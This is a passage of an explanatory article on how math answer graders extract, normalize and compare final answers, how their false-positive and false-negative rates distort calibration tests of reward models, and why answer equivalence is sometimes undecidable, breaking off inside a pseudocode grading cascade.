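# Answer checking and grader error in math verification, and what they do to tests of reward-model confidence

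## What does a math grader do, and why test a reward model against it?

A math grader, often called a verifier, is a program or sometimes a language model that decides whether the final answer in a response to a math problem matches a stored reference answer. Researchers use its verdicts to calculate accuracy on math benchmarks and to set the rewards that train most open reasoning models. They also treat the verdicts as ground truth when they test reward models, which score other models' responses. People read those scores as confidence that a response is correct.

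Graders make mistakes, sometimes on very simple things. Until early 2025, the grader for the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of language models, treated 7√0.5 and 7√(1/2) as different answers. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists this case among many others. Suppose the reference answer was 7√(1/2), and a reward model gave a response ending in 7√0.5 a 95% chance of being correct. The reward model did well, but it looks badly overconfident in the test results because the grader marked the response wrong.

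### From response to verdict

A response to a math problem can run to pages, but the grader checks only one expression from it. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes the usual grader as a program that extracts a piece of text, normalizes it and compares it with the reference answer.

Extraction means finding the part of the response that states the final answer. The old leaderboard grader searched for a set sentence beginning "Final answer is", so it extracted nothing from a response that ended "Concluding he has 5 cars" with the 5 in a box. Normalization means rewriting the answer in a standard form, for instance by removing spaces. Some normalizers have a rule that turns 0.5 into 1/2 but applies to no other number. The grader may then compare the answers as strings, numerical values or algebraic expressions. A failure at any step produces the same verdict as a wrong answer. The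 leaderboard grader parsed the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as just 0, and it did not match "k = 1" with "1".

Hugging Face replaced this grader with a better one, Math-Verify, and graded all 3,751 models again. The models had not changed, but the average model got credit for 61 more problems out of 1,324. The scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled, because those models usually put their answers in boxes that the old grader could not read.

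Graders come in three kinds. A rule-based grader carries out the steps above with hand-written rules, and it has trouble when equality depends on context. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of 0.5π and 90°, and of 3 hours and 180 minutes. An LLM judge is a language model that reads the reference answer, the response and usually the problem, then outputs whether the response agrees with the reference answer. A hybrid grader applies rules first and sends the responses they reject to an LLM judge for a second verdict.

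The choice of grader can change whether an individual answer is marked correct. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) shows the verdicts of several graders side by side. In one case, the reference answer was a list of ten whole numbers, and the response gave all ten, five in one box and five in another. One rule-based grader and OpenAI's model o3 accepted the response, but two other rule-based graders did not.

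### Reward models and their confidence

To build a reward model for mathematics, a developer can collect many solutions, run a grader on them, and train a model to predict the grader's verdicts. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) describes one such model, called an outcome reward model. It is a language model that predicts the word "correct" or "incorrect" after each step of a solution, and its training label is whether the final answer matched the reference. A process reward model scores the individual steps, using labels that come either from people who read the steps or from sampling. In sampling, a language model finishes the partial solution several times, and the label is the share of attempts that reach the right answer.

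Such a model typically outputs two raw numbers, one for "good" and one for "bad". *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard way to convert them to a probability. If d is the number for "good" minus the number for "bad", the probability of "good" is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88.

That formula guarantees a number between 0 and 1, but the reason to expect that number to be a probability comes from the training. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) gives the argument for the case of squared-error loss. If the model cannot tell apart a group of solutions, 70% of them labeled 1 and 30% labeled 0, and outputs q for all of them, its average loss is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is smallest at q = 0.7. The best output is therefore the share of solutions labeled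 1. Because the labels are a grader's verdicts, the model learns the probability that the grader accepts a solution, rather than the probability that the solution is correct.

Many general-purpose reward models learn instead from pairs of responses in which someone preferred one. Their raw scores have no fixed zero, so only the difference between two scores is meaningful. *WildReward* (2026) converts that difference into a confidence with Platt scaling, which fits two constants and applies the same S-shaped curve. The result is the probability that one response beats another, not the probability that either is correct. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tested preference-trained models on RewardBench2, a benchmark where the model has to rank the right response first. Models that ranked higher for trustworthy confidence also tended to rank higher in most subjects, but the link was weak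 in math and precise instruction following. The paper's explanation is that one small slip ruins a whole solution in these subjects, so confidence predicts correctness less well.

The exact probabilities matter little for picking the best of several solutions, because only the order of the scores counts. They matter when someone acts on them, as Park and colleagues do to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then log(1 − C) / log(1 − p) attempts, rounded up, give a chance of at least C that at least one is correct. For C = 0.99, that is 7 attempts at p = 0.5 and 44 at p = 0.1. If a reward model outputs 0.5 when the true probability is 0.1, sampling stops after 7 attempts, with a 48% chance that none is correct.

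Much of the interest in reward models comes from the hope that they can supervise work that people cannot judge. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, simulated that situation on a small scale with MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty. They trained reward models with human supervision on levels 1 to 3 only, then used them to choose among solutions to problems of every level. Mathematics suits this test because a rater who cannot follow a level 5 solution can still check whether it ends in the right number, and so can a program. With a reward model weighting 1,024 sampled solutions per problem, their larger language model reached 52.5% on a 500-problem test set. Somebody still has to establish each reference answer, but *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that once it exists, any number of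 responses can be scored automatically. The accuracy of a reward-model test on hard problems then depends on the accuracy of the grader.

### Counting a grader's errors

A grader can make two kinds of error. The table below lists them separately, using invented counts for 1,000 responses, of which 600 are correct.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer correct | 516 | 84 | 600 |
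| Answer wrong | 4 | 396 | 400 |
| Total | 520 | 480 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate, a, is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, which is 4/400 = 0.01 in this example. The false negative rate, b, is the share of correct answers that it rejects, which is 84/600 = 0.14. These rates are realistic for a rule-based grader. Huang and colleagues found that such graders rejected 14% of correct responses on average, and that more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct.

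The false omission rate, which is the share of rejected answers that were correct, is easy to mistake for b. Here it is 17.5%, because 84 of the 480 rejected answers were correct. It depends on how many answers were correct to begin with, so it changes when the same grader grades answers from a stronger or weaker model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader error, cites an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct. That figure is a false omission rate, so it does not mean that the grader rejected 38.5% of correct answers.

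The quantity J = 1 − a − b sums up how much information a verdict carries. In the table J is 0.85. A perfect grader has J = 1. A grader that ignored the answers and accepted 30% of them at random would have a = 0.3, b = 0.7 and J = 0. J also links the accuracy that a grader reports to the true accuracy. If errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, then

reported accuracy = a + J × true accuracy,

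and for the table that gives 0.01 + 0.85 × 0.60 = 0.52, which matches the 520 acceptances.

### Scoring confidence

A reward model is calibrated if 80% of the responses to which it gives 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other confidence level. Suppose it has scored ten responses using only two confidence levels.

| Confidence | Responses | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
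| 0.4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), we group responses with similar confidence and find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. Here both gaps are zero (4/5 = 0.8 and 2/5 = 0.4), so the ECE is 0. With real data, the result depends on how the responses are grouped. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses ten groups.

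The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The five responses at 0.8 contribute 4 × 0.2² + 1 × 0.8² = 0.80, and the five at 0.4 contribute 2 × 0.6² + 3 × 0.4² = 1.20. The sum is 2.00, so the mean over ten responses is 0.20. Even a calibrated model usually has a Brier score above zero, because a confidence such as 0.8 never equals an outcome of 0 or 1.

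AUROC measures discrimination. It is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 12 of them, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2. The AUROC is therefore (12 + 10/2)/24 = 0.71, compared with 0.5 for chance.

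Describing a reward model takes more than one of these measures. A model that gave all ten responses a confidence of 0.6 would also have an ECE of 0, since six of the ten are correct, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because identical scores cannot separate correct responses from incorrect ones.

If the grader rejects one of the four correct responses at 0.8 because its final answer is 0.5 and the reference is 1/2, only three of those five responses count as correct. The reward model's output hasn't changed, but the ECE rises from 0 to 0.10, the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.26, and the AUROC falls from 0.71 to 0.60.

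Published tests use the second set of numbers, since the grader's verdicts are what researchers have. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) defines the outcome in both formulas as correctness "determined by a verifier". Damani and colleagues reduced the ECE of a model's own stated confidence on math problems from 0.26 to 0.10. They used Math-Verify to check which answers were correct.

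### What "correct" can mean

A grader's acceptance can mean that the answer matches the key (the reference answer), that the answer is true, or that the reasoning behind it is sound. Problems arise in the less common cases where only some of these hold.

An answer can be correct without matching the key algebraically. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) includes the instructions for an LLM judge, and one example is a problem that asks whether some fraction equal to 7/13 has a denominator 24 larger than its numerator. The key is 28/52, but the judge has instructions to accept "Yes", which answers the question even though no symbolic comparison could equate it with 28/52. The key can also be wrong, and then a grader that follows it rejects the correct answer and accepts a wrong one.

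Most figures for a and b concern the match between the response and the key. Huang and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o decide whether each of 8,000 responses agreed with the key. They checked 1,000 of its decisions against human judgments and found close agreement. Their 14% therefore measures failures to recognize a match and does not include errors in the keys.

Requiring sound reasoning is stricter than requiring a correct final answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared ways of supervising reward models and found final-answer checking the weaker source of labels, which the paper attributes to solutions that reach the right answer by incorrect reasoning. Gupta and Joshi count accepting such a solution as a false positive if the reward should reflect valid reasoning, but not as an error if only the final answer matters. This distinction is a particular problem for testing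 process reward models. If a model correctly gives a low score to a solution because of a faulty step, a test based on final answers will record the model as underconfident whenever that solution ends in the right answer.

### The grader's share of the error

Tests of process reward models have mostly found overconfidence. Park and colleagues had language models finish each partial solution eight times and compared the share of successes with the reward model's score. The scores were too high on average, especially for weak language models and hard problems. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, ran a similar test with sixteen completions and an LLM judge. They found the same bias, which was larger on problems unlike the training data. They attribute the bias to a mismatch between the strong model whose solutions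 typically supply the training labels and the weaker model that solves the test problems.

A grader that rejects correct answers would produce some of this bias by itself, because it lowers the measured success rate without changing the reward model's scores. A grader that accepts wrong answers would hide some of the bias. How much of a reward model's measured error comes from the grader?

Rough arithmetic suggests that the grader's share of the measured overconfidence varies a great deal from test to test. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found a rule-based grader with b = 0.104 and a = 0 on MATH-500, the same 500-problem test set that Park and colleagues used. With that grader, a language model with a true accuracy of 89% would appear to have 80%, which is about what Park and colleagues report for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. This 9-point gap is nearly as large as the ECE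 of 0.098 they measured on that model's solutions, so a grader of that quality could account for almost all of it. On problems from AIME, a much harder competition, the ECE for another model was 0.51 at an accuracy of 14%. There the same grader would lower the measured accuracy by less than 2 points, and nearly all of the overconfidence would come from the reward model.

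## When are two answers equivalent, and can a program always tell?

A grader's error rates depend on what counts as a match, and more than one standard is reasonable. If the reference answer is 2x, then x + x is equal to it, but a teacher who asked for a simplified expression might still mark it wrong. At least four relations between answers matter for grading.

Two answers are the same string if they have the same characters in the same order. They are the same expression up to rearrangement if reordering and regrouping sums and products turns one into the other, without any calculation. They have the same value if they are equal numbers or, when they contain variables, equal for every input, which makes them the same function. They are the same answer if both answer the problem's question.

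| Reference and response | Same string | Same up to rearrangement | Same value or function | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y and y + x | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 2x and x + x | no | no | yes | usually |
| x² + 2x + 1 and (x + 1)², if the problem says "expand" | no | no | yes | no |
| 28/52 and "Yes" | no | no | no | yes |

The last row is the yes-or-no problem from the previous section. Identical strings have the same value, and so do rearrangements of one expression. But equality with the reference answer is neither necessary nor sufficient for a response to answer the question.

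### Separate tests for value and form

Programs that mark students' homework need the same distinctions. STACK, an open-source system for marking online mathematics questions, has a different test for each standard, and the teacher who writes a question picks one. STACK's *Equivalence answer tests* lists several, roughly from strictest to loosest. CasEqual accepts two expressions only if they have the same parse tree, the program's record of which operations apply to which parts. The test cases in STACK's *CasEqual* include a response of 0.5 to a teacher's answer of 1/2, which gets no marks but is noted as algebraically equivalent. EqualComAss ignores order and grouping, so it matches x + y with y + x but not x + x with 2x. AlgEquiv, the most common choice, subtracts one expression from the other, simplifies the difference and accepts the response if the result is 0.

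Teachers can also set a standard between these. STACK's *Rule-based answer tests* describes an extended version of EqualComAss to which the teacher adds rules one at a time, such as "1 times anything is that thing". In one example, students must find the prime factorization 3 × 7² × 11. With three added rules, STACK also accepts 2⁰ × 3 × 5⁰ × 7² × 11. It would not accept 1617, which has the same value but isn't factored.

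Other tests check the form of an answer. For a question that asks for a single fraction, STACK checks both that the response equals the teacher's answer and that it is one fraction. A further test, *LowestTerms*, checks whether the fraction is in lowest terms, and it rejects 2/4 but accepts 0.5.

A grader for language models usually has to apply one procedure to thousands of problems, because nobody has recorded for each problem whether the form of the answer matters. If the procedure checks only whether two expressions are equal in value, it will accept x² − 1 as a factorization of x² − 1.

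### Equal for some inputs only

Some pairs of expressions are equal for certain inputs and unequal for others. For example, √(x²) equals x when x is zero or positive, but when x = −3, √(x²) is 3. If x is the length of a side, a response that replaces √(x²) with x is correct, but a grader that sees only the two expressions has no information that x is a length.

This problem came up at Isaac Physics, an online platform with physics and mathematics questions. Its *Marking Maths, Part 2* describes a question with the answer F/m, a force divided by a mass. One complicated response simplifies to F/m for positive quantities, but SymPy, a computer algebra library that many language-model graders also use, did not match it to F/m. This happened because its variables can be complex numbers by default, and √(x²) need not equal x when x is complex.

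Powers cause similar trouble. STACK's *Simplification & ordering* explains why AlgEquiv treats (aˣ)ʸ and aˣʸ as different unless the teacher specifies that a is positive. If the two were always equal, then −1 = (−1)^(2 × 1/2) = ((−1)²)^(1/2) = 1.

The expressions (x² − 1)/(x − 1) and x + 1 agree everywhere except at x = 1, where the fraction is undefined and x + 1 is 2. A program that simplifies their difference will normally cancel x − 1 and get 0. Most teachers would accept this cancellation, except perhaps in a lesson on continuity. According to STACK's *Equivalence assessment*, when the system checks a student's line-by-line working, it tracks the set of values for which each expression is defined, but it accepts without comment any step that enlarges this set.

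### Disputes about convention

Whether two answers are equivalent often depends on what the problem required, even when the mathematics is not in dispute. If the reference is 2/3, an answer of 0.67 is a different number, so whether it is acceptable depends on whether the problem allowed rounding, and to how many places. The fractions 2/4 and 1/2 are equal, so 2/4 is wrong only if the student had to reduce the fraction. A response of "180" is right when the reference is "3 hours" if the problem asked for minutes. The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 1) are different points in the plane, but they are the same answer if they list the two solutions of a quadratic equation.

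The derivative of x³/3 is x², so x³/3 is an antiderivative of x², but the usual convention is to write x³/3 + C, where C stands for any constant. STACK's *Int* shows a response of x³/3 getting no marks, with feedback that it needs a constant but otherwise appears to be correct. The AlgEquiv test also treats c and C as different variables, so STACK's *Authoring quick start 3* has teachers switch to the Int test, which accepts any letter. STACK can also check the antiderivative and the constant separately, so a teacher can give credit for one without the other.

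The equations (x − 2)² = 0 and x = 2 have the same solution, but AlgEquiv treats them as different because it counts how many times each root occurs. A teacher who cares only about the solution would treat them as equivalent.

These cases also affect the measurement of grader error. Suppose a grader rejects 0.67 when the correct answer is 2/3. The rejection is a false negative if the person checking the grader's verdicts would accept 0.67, but it is correct if that person insists on exact values. Two careful checkers can therefore find different error rates for the same grader.

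### Richardson's theorem

For some classes of expressions, no program can always tell whether two expressions represent the same function, even once all the conventions are settled.

Daniel Richardson proved the classic result in 1968. Weisstein, in *Richardson's Theorem*, states it for the class of expressions that one can write with

- the rational numbers, π and ln 2,
- the variable x,
- addition, multiplication and composition (putting one function inside another), and
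- the sine, exponential and absolute value functions.

No algorithm can always determine whether an expression from this class equals 0 for every x. Two expressions f and g are the same function exactly when f − g is 0 for every x, so no algorithm can always determine whether two answers from this class are equal either.

The proof turns a question about whole numbers into one about functions. Hilbert's tenth problem asks for an algorithm that decides whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients, such as p(x, y) = 0, has a solution in integers. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970 that there is no such algorithm. Now consider the function

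p(x, y)² + sin²(πx) + sin²(πy).

The function is a sum of three squares, so it is 0 only when all three are 0. Since sin(πx) is 0 exactly when x is an integer, the function reaches 0 exactly when p(x, y) = 0 has an integer solution. A program that could always tell whether such a function reaches 0 would solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which no program can do.

Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable problems*, extends this result to equality. A more careful construction shows that no program can decide in general whether a function is ever negative, even a function of only one variable. A function f is never negative exactly when |f| and f are the same function, so no program can always tell whether |f| and f are equal. Since |f| is the same as √(f²), this is the earlier problem of comparing √(x²) with x, but with a complicated function in place of x. Poonen mentions that automatic homework graders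 have to make such comparisons.

Richardson's list includes ln 2 because the tenth problem was still open in 1968, so Richardson started from a similar result about equations containing powers such as 2ˣ, which equals e^(x ln 2). Mathematicians later made the class smaller for a related question, whether a function has a root. According to Laczkovich (2025), *Schanuel's conjecture and the roots of elementary functions*, the smallest class for which this is known to be undecidable uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication of 1, x, sin(xⁿ) and sin(x sin(xⁿ)). For equality, arcsine can replace absolute value. Laczkovich, in *Elementary functions*, notes that it is undecidable whether an elementary function is identically zero, at least if arcsine counts as elementary.

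The theorem rules out a program that always finishes and is always right on the whole class, but a program can still be right about any particular pair, or about every pair in a smaller class. A program can also avoid mistakes by sometimes giving no verdict. STACK's *Answer tests* includes a third result, "fail", for cases where the test itself breaks down. Most graders for language models have only two verdicts, so they reject an answer when they can't establish equality.

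### What a program can always decide

For the most common kinds of answer, exact methods exist:

- **Integers.** Compare the digits.
- **Rational numbers.** a/b equals c/d exactly when ad = bc. For 6/8 and 9/12, both products are 72.
- **Polynomials with rational coefficients.** Multiply out, collect like terms and compare the coefficients.
- **Algebraic numbers.** These are the roots of polynomials with integer coefficients, such as √2. A polynomial and an interval containing just one of its roots identify each real one exactly, and a program can compare two numbers in this form.

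Poonen describes Alfred Tarski's much more general method, which decides whether any statement about real numbers is true, as long as the statement uses only addition, multiplication, comparison and the phrases "for all" and "there exists".

An expression can belong to a decidable class and still defeat a working grader. The *Equivalence answer tests* page gives an example from Cardano, a 16th-century mathematician:

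∛(√108 + 10) − ∛(√108 − 10) = 2.

AlgEquiv cannot establish this, although school algebra is enough to prove it. Call the two cube roots u and v, and let t = u − v. Then u³ − v³ = 20 and uv = ∛(108 − 100) = 2. Expanding t³ gives u³ − v³ − 3uv(u − v), which is 20 − 6t, so t³ + 6t = 20. The only real solution is t = 2, because t³ + 6t increases with t.

Answers containing π are usually no harder. π is not the root of any nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients, so a program can treat it as a variable. Thus 3π + 2 and 2π + 5 differ because their coefficients do. A program can also compare many trigonometric answers. Laczkovich proves that if we write a function as a polynomial in x, sin(xⁿ) and cos(xⁿ), and replace every cos² with 1 − sin², the result is unique. For example, replacing cos²x in cos²x − sin²x gives 1 − 2sin²x, so those two expressions are equivalent.

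Exponentials of exponentials are harder. Poonen's example is the equation e^(e^r) + e^s + t = 0, where r, s and t are rational. In 2012 nobody knew how to decide which values satisfy it. Schanuel's conjecture in number theory would rule out accidental equalities of this kind, and if it is true, an algorithm exists.

Running time is a more common obstacle than missing theory. Multiplying out (x − a)⁶⁰⁰⁰ compares it exactly with (a − x)⁶⁰⁰⁰, but takes too long for a student waiting for a mark. STACK's *Equivalence answer tests* also warns that factoring can cause timeouts. Teachers can switch factoring off, but the test is then weaker.

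### Testing at random points

Instead of simplifying two expressions, a program can substitute numbers for the variables and compare the results. For polynomials, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits the probability that this test judges two different polynomials equal. If their difference has total degree d and the value of each variable is chosen at random from a set S, the probability that they agree at the chosen point is at most d/|S|, where |S| is the number of values in the set.

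Two different polynomials in one variable, each of degree 10, can agree at no more than 10 values, because their difference is a nonzero polynomial with at most 10 roots. If we pick a value at random from 1,000 possibilities, the chance that the two agree there is at most 1%. Two independent tests reduce the chance of error to at most 1 in 10,000, and three to at most 1 in a million.

The method is fast even when multiplying out is impractical. To compare (x − a)⁶⁰⁰⁰ and (a − x)⁶⁰⁰⁰, we could set x = 5 and a = 3 and get 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ and (−2)⁶⁰⁰⁰, which are equal. If the two polynomials were different, values of x and a chosen at random from a million numbers would give different results at least 99.4% of the time.

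With exact arithmetic, this test never rejects a correct polynomial, because equal polynomials agree everywhere, so its only possible errors are false positives. A program that accepts an answer only if it can simplify the difference between that answer and the reference to 0 tends to make the opposite error. It rejects correct answers when it fails to complete the simplification.

The lemma does not cover other functions. Testing sin(πx) only at integers would never distinguish it from 0, because it is 0 at every integer. Testing √(x²) against x only at positive numbers would always find them equal, which may or may not be what the problem's writer intended. Isaac Physics added random testing because its developers could not tell whether SymPy had rejected an answer because it was wrong or because it was too hard to simplify. When expressions agreed at random points, they flagged a possible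 match for a person to review instead of accepting the answer automatically.

### Rounding errors

Random tests often use floating-point numbers, which computers normally store to about 16 significant digits. MathWorld's *Ramanujan Constant* gives an extreme example of what this can miss:

e^(π√163) = 262537412640768743.99999999999925…

The number e^(π√163) is irrational, but it differs from the integer 262537412640768744 by less than a trillionth. Telling them apart takes more than 30 significant digits. Varadhan (2015), in *Ramanujan and the accuracy of floating point computations*, calculated the number in the programming language R and got 262537412640768256, which is 488 too low. This rounding error is hundreds of trillions of times larger than the difference the program would need to detect. Any grader that allows for errors this large will accept the integer as equal to e^(π√163).

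A grader that allows for no rounding error makes the opposite mistake and rejects some correct answers. AlgEquiv can fail to match 452 with 4.52 × 10², so STACK recommends its numerical tests for decimals instead. Those tests need a tolerance, which can let wrong answers through. A grader that accepts any number within 0.01% of the reference will accept 100,001 for a counting problem whose answer is 100,000.

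Calculating more digits can prove that two numbers differ, but agreement to any number of digits is not enough to prove that they are equal. To prove equality, we also need to know how close two different numbers of the same kind can be. Mathematicians have such bounds for algebraic numbers, so calculating enough digits shows whether two of them are equal.

### How much does undecidability matter?

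Undecidability matters very little for competition mathematics. Most answers are integers, fractions, roots, multiples of π or short polynomials, and a program can always decide whether two of these are equivalent. The same is true of answers that the old Open LLM Leaderboard grader failed to match, such as 7√0.5 and 7√(1/2). Richardson's theorem guarantees that any grader for the full class of expressions will fail on some pair, but those pairs come from encoding equations unrelated to contest problems. The theorem can't explain why rule-based graders rejected 14% of correct responses in the tests by Huang and colleagues. The likelier causes are failures to find or parse the answer, simplifiers that are incomplete or run out of time, and conventions that the grader doesn't support. Developers can reduce all of these with better programs or better-written problems.

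Some contests avoid most of the difficulty by requiring integers. Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999. If the natural answer to a problem is a fraction, the problem asks for something like m + n, where m/n is the fraction in lowest terms. A student who finds 1/2, 2/4 or 0.5 has to report 3 in each case. Because the problem states that the fraction must be reduced, the grader doesn't have to guess whether reducing it is required. Requiring integers also removes questions about rounding, the order of a list and constants of integration.

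The grader still has to find the integer in the response and read "033" as 33, and the reference answer still has to be right. The conversion also loses information. If the correct fraction is 1/4, a student who wrongly gets 2/3 will still report the correct answer, 5.

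## How do string matching and symbolic comparison reach a verdict?

Many of a rule-based grader's mistakes happen while it is extracting the answer, before it compares anything. According to Gupta and Joshi, extraction alone can shift scores on MATH by up to 10 points.

### Finding the answer

Suppose a response ends "So she has `\boxed{18}` eggs left after 3 days." The result depends on the extraction rule:

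| Extraction rule | Extracted text | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The last `\boxed{}` | 18 | The response has no box, or has several boxes that each hold part of the answer |
| A line with "Answer:" or "the answer is" | nothing | The response introduces its answer in other words |
| A fixed closing sentence | nothing | The response doesn't use exactly that sentence |
| The last number | 3 | Another number follows the answer, or the answer isn't a single number |

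In LaTeX, the typesetting language in which most language models write mathematics, the command `\boxed{}` draws a box around its contents. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced the MATH problems and put the final answer of each reference solution in such a box so that a program could find it. The program searches for the last box and counts opening and closing braces to find where it ends, because answers can contain braces too. In `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`, stopping at the first closing brace would extract `\frac{1`. If a response reaches its length limit before the box closes, the usual code extracts nothing.

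*Auditing the Judge* (2026) counts a response without a boxed answer as wrong. It excludes a problem if the reference solution has no boxed answer, because there is nothing to compare responses with. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) avoids missing boxes in one experiment by prompting the model with "Final answer:" and an open box, so the model only has to fill it in.

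A phrase such as "the answer is" marks where the answer starts without requiring LaTeX, but nothing marks where it ends. If the program takes the rest of the line, it extracts "5 because 5 is prime" from "The answer is 5 because 5 is prime".

A fixed closing sentence lets a grader locate the answer. The old Open LLM Leaderboard required responses to end with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct.", and the grader extracted the text in the [ANSWER] position. The wording came from the work on Minerva, Google's 2022 math model. Hugging Face found that the grader extracted nothing from responses that ended with different wording.

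Taking the last number in a response as its answer almost always yields something to compare with the reference. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with numerical answers, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* uses this rule only after looking for the dataset's own answer marker, a box and "the answer is". *Entropy Regularization* (2026) does not use it on MATH, because a digit somewhere in the reasoning can match the reference by coincidence. If a response stops halfway at "so f(3) = 7" and the reference is 7, the rule marks it correct. The rule also extracts only the 4 from an answer of 3/4.

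### The MATH normalizer

The code released with MATH compares two strings after rewriting both. AG2's *is_equiv* describes the goal as ignoring differences of formatting in units, fractions, square roots and superfluous LaTeX. nvan13, in *HRA / llama /inference /util.py*, shares a copy of the code, which applies these rules in order:

1. Delete line breaks and the spacing command `\!`, which appears in numbers such as `40,\!000`.
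2. Turn double backslashes into single ones.
3. Replace `\dfrac` and `\tfrac`, which set fractions in different sizes, with `\frac`.
4. Delete `\left` and `\right`, which only adjust the size of brackets.
5. Delete degree signs and dollar signs.
6. Delete a unit at the end, if it has the form `\text{ cm}`.
7. Delete percent signs.
8. Put a zero before a bare decimal point, so .5 becomes 0.5.
9. If there is exactly one equals sign, with at most two characters before it, keep only what comes after it. This turns "k = 1" into "1".
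10. Add missing braces to square roots, so `\sqrt3` becomes `\sqrt{3}`.
11. Delete all spaces.
12. Add missing braces to fractions, so `\frac12` becomes `\frac{1}{2}`.
13. If the whole string is now 0.5, replace it with `\frac{1}{2}`.
14. Turn a ratio of two integers, such as 3/4, into `\frac{3}{4}`.

The original grader accepts the response if the two strings are now identical.

The order of the rules sometimes matters. An answer of .5 matches 1/2 only because rule 8 turns .5 into 0.5 before rule 13 turns 0.5 into 1/2. No rule converts 0.25 to 1/4, so those two never match. The rules keep commas, so a reference of `40,\!000` becomes "40,000" and doesn't match a response of 40000. Deleting percent signs makes 50% match 50 but not 0.5. Deleting units makes 3 centimeters match 3 meters.

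These rules were more reasonable in 2021 than they look now. MATH's reference answers followed formatting rules meant to give each answer a single standard form. The normalizer only had to undo small departures from that form, and a model trained on MATH solutions would mostly write its answers the same way. A model trained on other material may write 0.25 instead of 1/4.

String comparison is still in use. In November 2026, *Auditing the Judge* compared MATH answers as strings after normalizing the LaTeX, with a numerical comparison only when both answers were plain decimals or integers. Its rule treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different, so it is stricter on this pair than the 2021 code. The paper warns that the rule may mislabel equivalent answers, but it does not test how much symbolic comparison would change the results.

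### Adding algebra

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the Minerva paper, used the algebra library SymPy to compare answers, so that 1/√3 would match √3/3. No reasonable list of string replacements covers such cases. The program has to parse each string into an expression SymPy can calculate with. It can then check whether the difference between the two expressions simplifies to 0, as STACK's AlgEquiv does.

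OpenAI's grader for PRM800K combines string matching and symbolic comparison. PRM800K is the dataset of 800,000 step-by-step labels that accompanied *Let's Verify Step by Step*. The grader first runs the MATH normalizer and accepts identical strings. If they differ, it applies a second normalizer, which deletes common units, replaces "million" with a power of ten and rewrites 7 3/4 as 7 + 3/4. If the strings still differ, it splits lists such as (1, 2) into elements and compares the corresponding elements with SymPy.

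OpenAI made this grader deliberately conservative, and it runs several checks before the algebra. If both answers are plain fractions, they must be identical, so 2/4 does not match 1/2 on any problem. If one answer is an integer and the other isn't written as one, the grader rejects the response, so 4/2 does not match 2. It also skips SymPy when the two answers together contain more than two different letters. This keeps ordinary words out of the algebra, but it means the grader matches x + y with y + x and fails to match x + y + z with z + y + x.

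The graders that DeepSeek and Qwen released with their math models belong to a later branch of the same family. The Qwen version first checks whether both answers are numbers. If they are, it compares the response with the reference, the reference divided by 100 and the reference times 100, and accepts a relative difference of up to 0.0001 from any of them. A response of 0.5 therefore matches a reference of 50%, even if an earlier step has deleted the percent sign. The drawback is that a response of 3 also matches a reference of 300.

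If the answers aren't both numbers, the Qwen grader tries several parsers in turn, simplifies the difference between the two expressions, and as a last resort evaluates both as decimals. It compares matrices entry by entry. For two equations, it moves everything to one side of each and checks whether the resulting expressions are equal or differ only in sign. The grader can run these checks in a separate process with a time limit, one second by default, because SymPy can run almost indefinitely on a strange response.

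Before trying algebra, the Qwen grader also deletes all braces and parentheses and accepts the response if the remaining strings match. This check is meant to match (1, 2) with 1, 2, but it also turns 2(x + 1) into 2x + 1, and both `\frac{1}{23}` and `\frac{12}{3}` into `\frac123`. The grader therefore accepts `\frac{12}{3}`, which equals 4, when the correct answer is 1/23.

Normalizers in this family have also gained rules. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils* contains a simplified Qwen normalizer that converts number words to digits, so "twelve" becomes 12, and removes any unit that appears on its list.

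### A three-stage cascade

Most of these programs are variations on a cascade that tries cheap comparisons before expensive ones:

```
grade(response, reference):
    answer = extract(response)
    if there is no answer: return WRONG
    a = remove_spaces(answer)
    r = remove_spaces(reference)

    # Stage 1: strings
    if a and r are identical: return CORRECT

    # Stage 2: numbers
    if a and r are both plain numbers:
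        if |a - r| <= 0.0001 * |r|: return CORRECT
        else: return WRONG

    # Stage 3: algebra, for at most 5 seconds
    try:
        if simplify(parse(a) - parse(r)) is 0: return CORRECT
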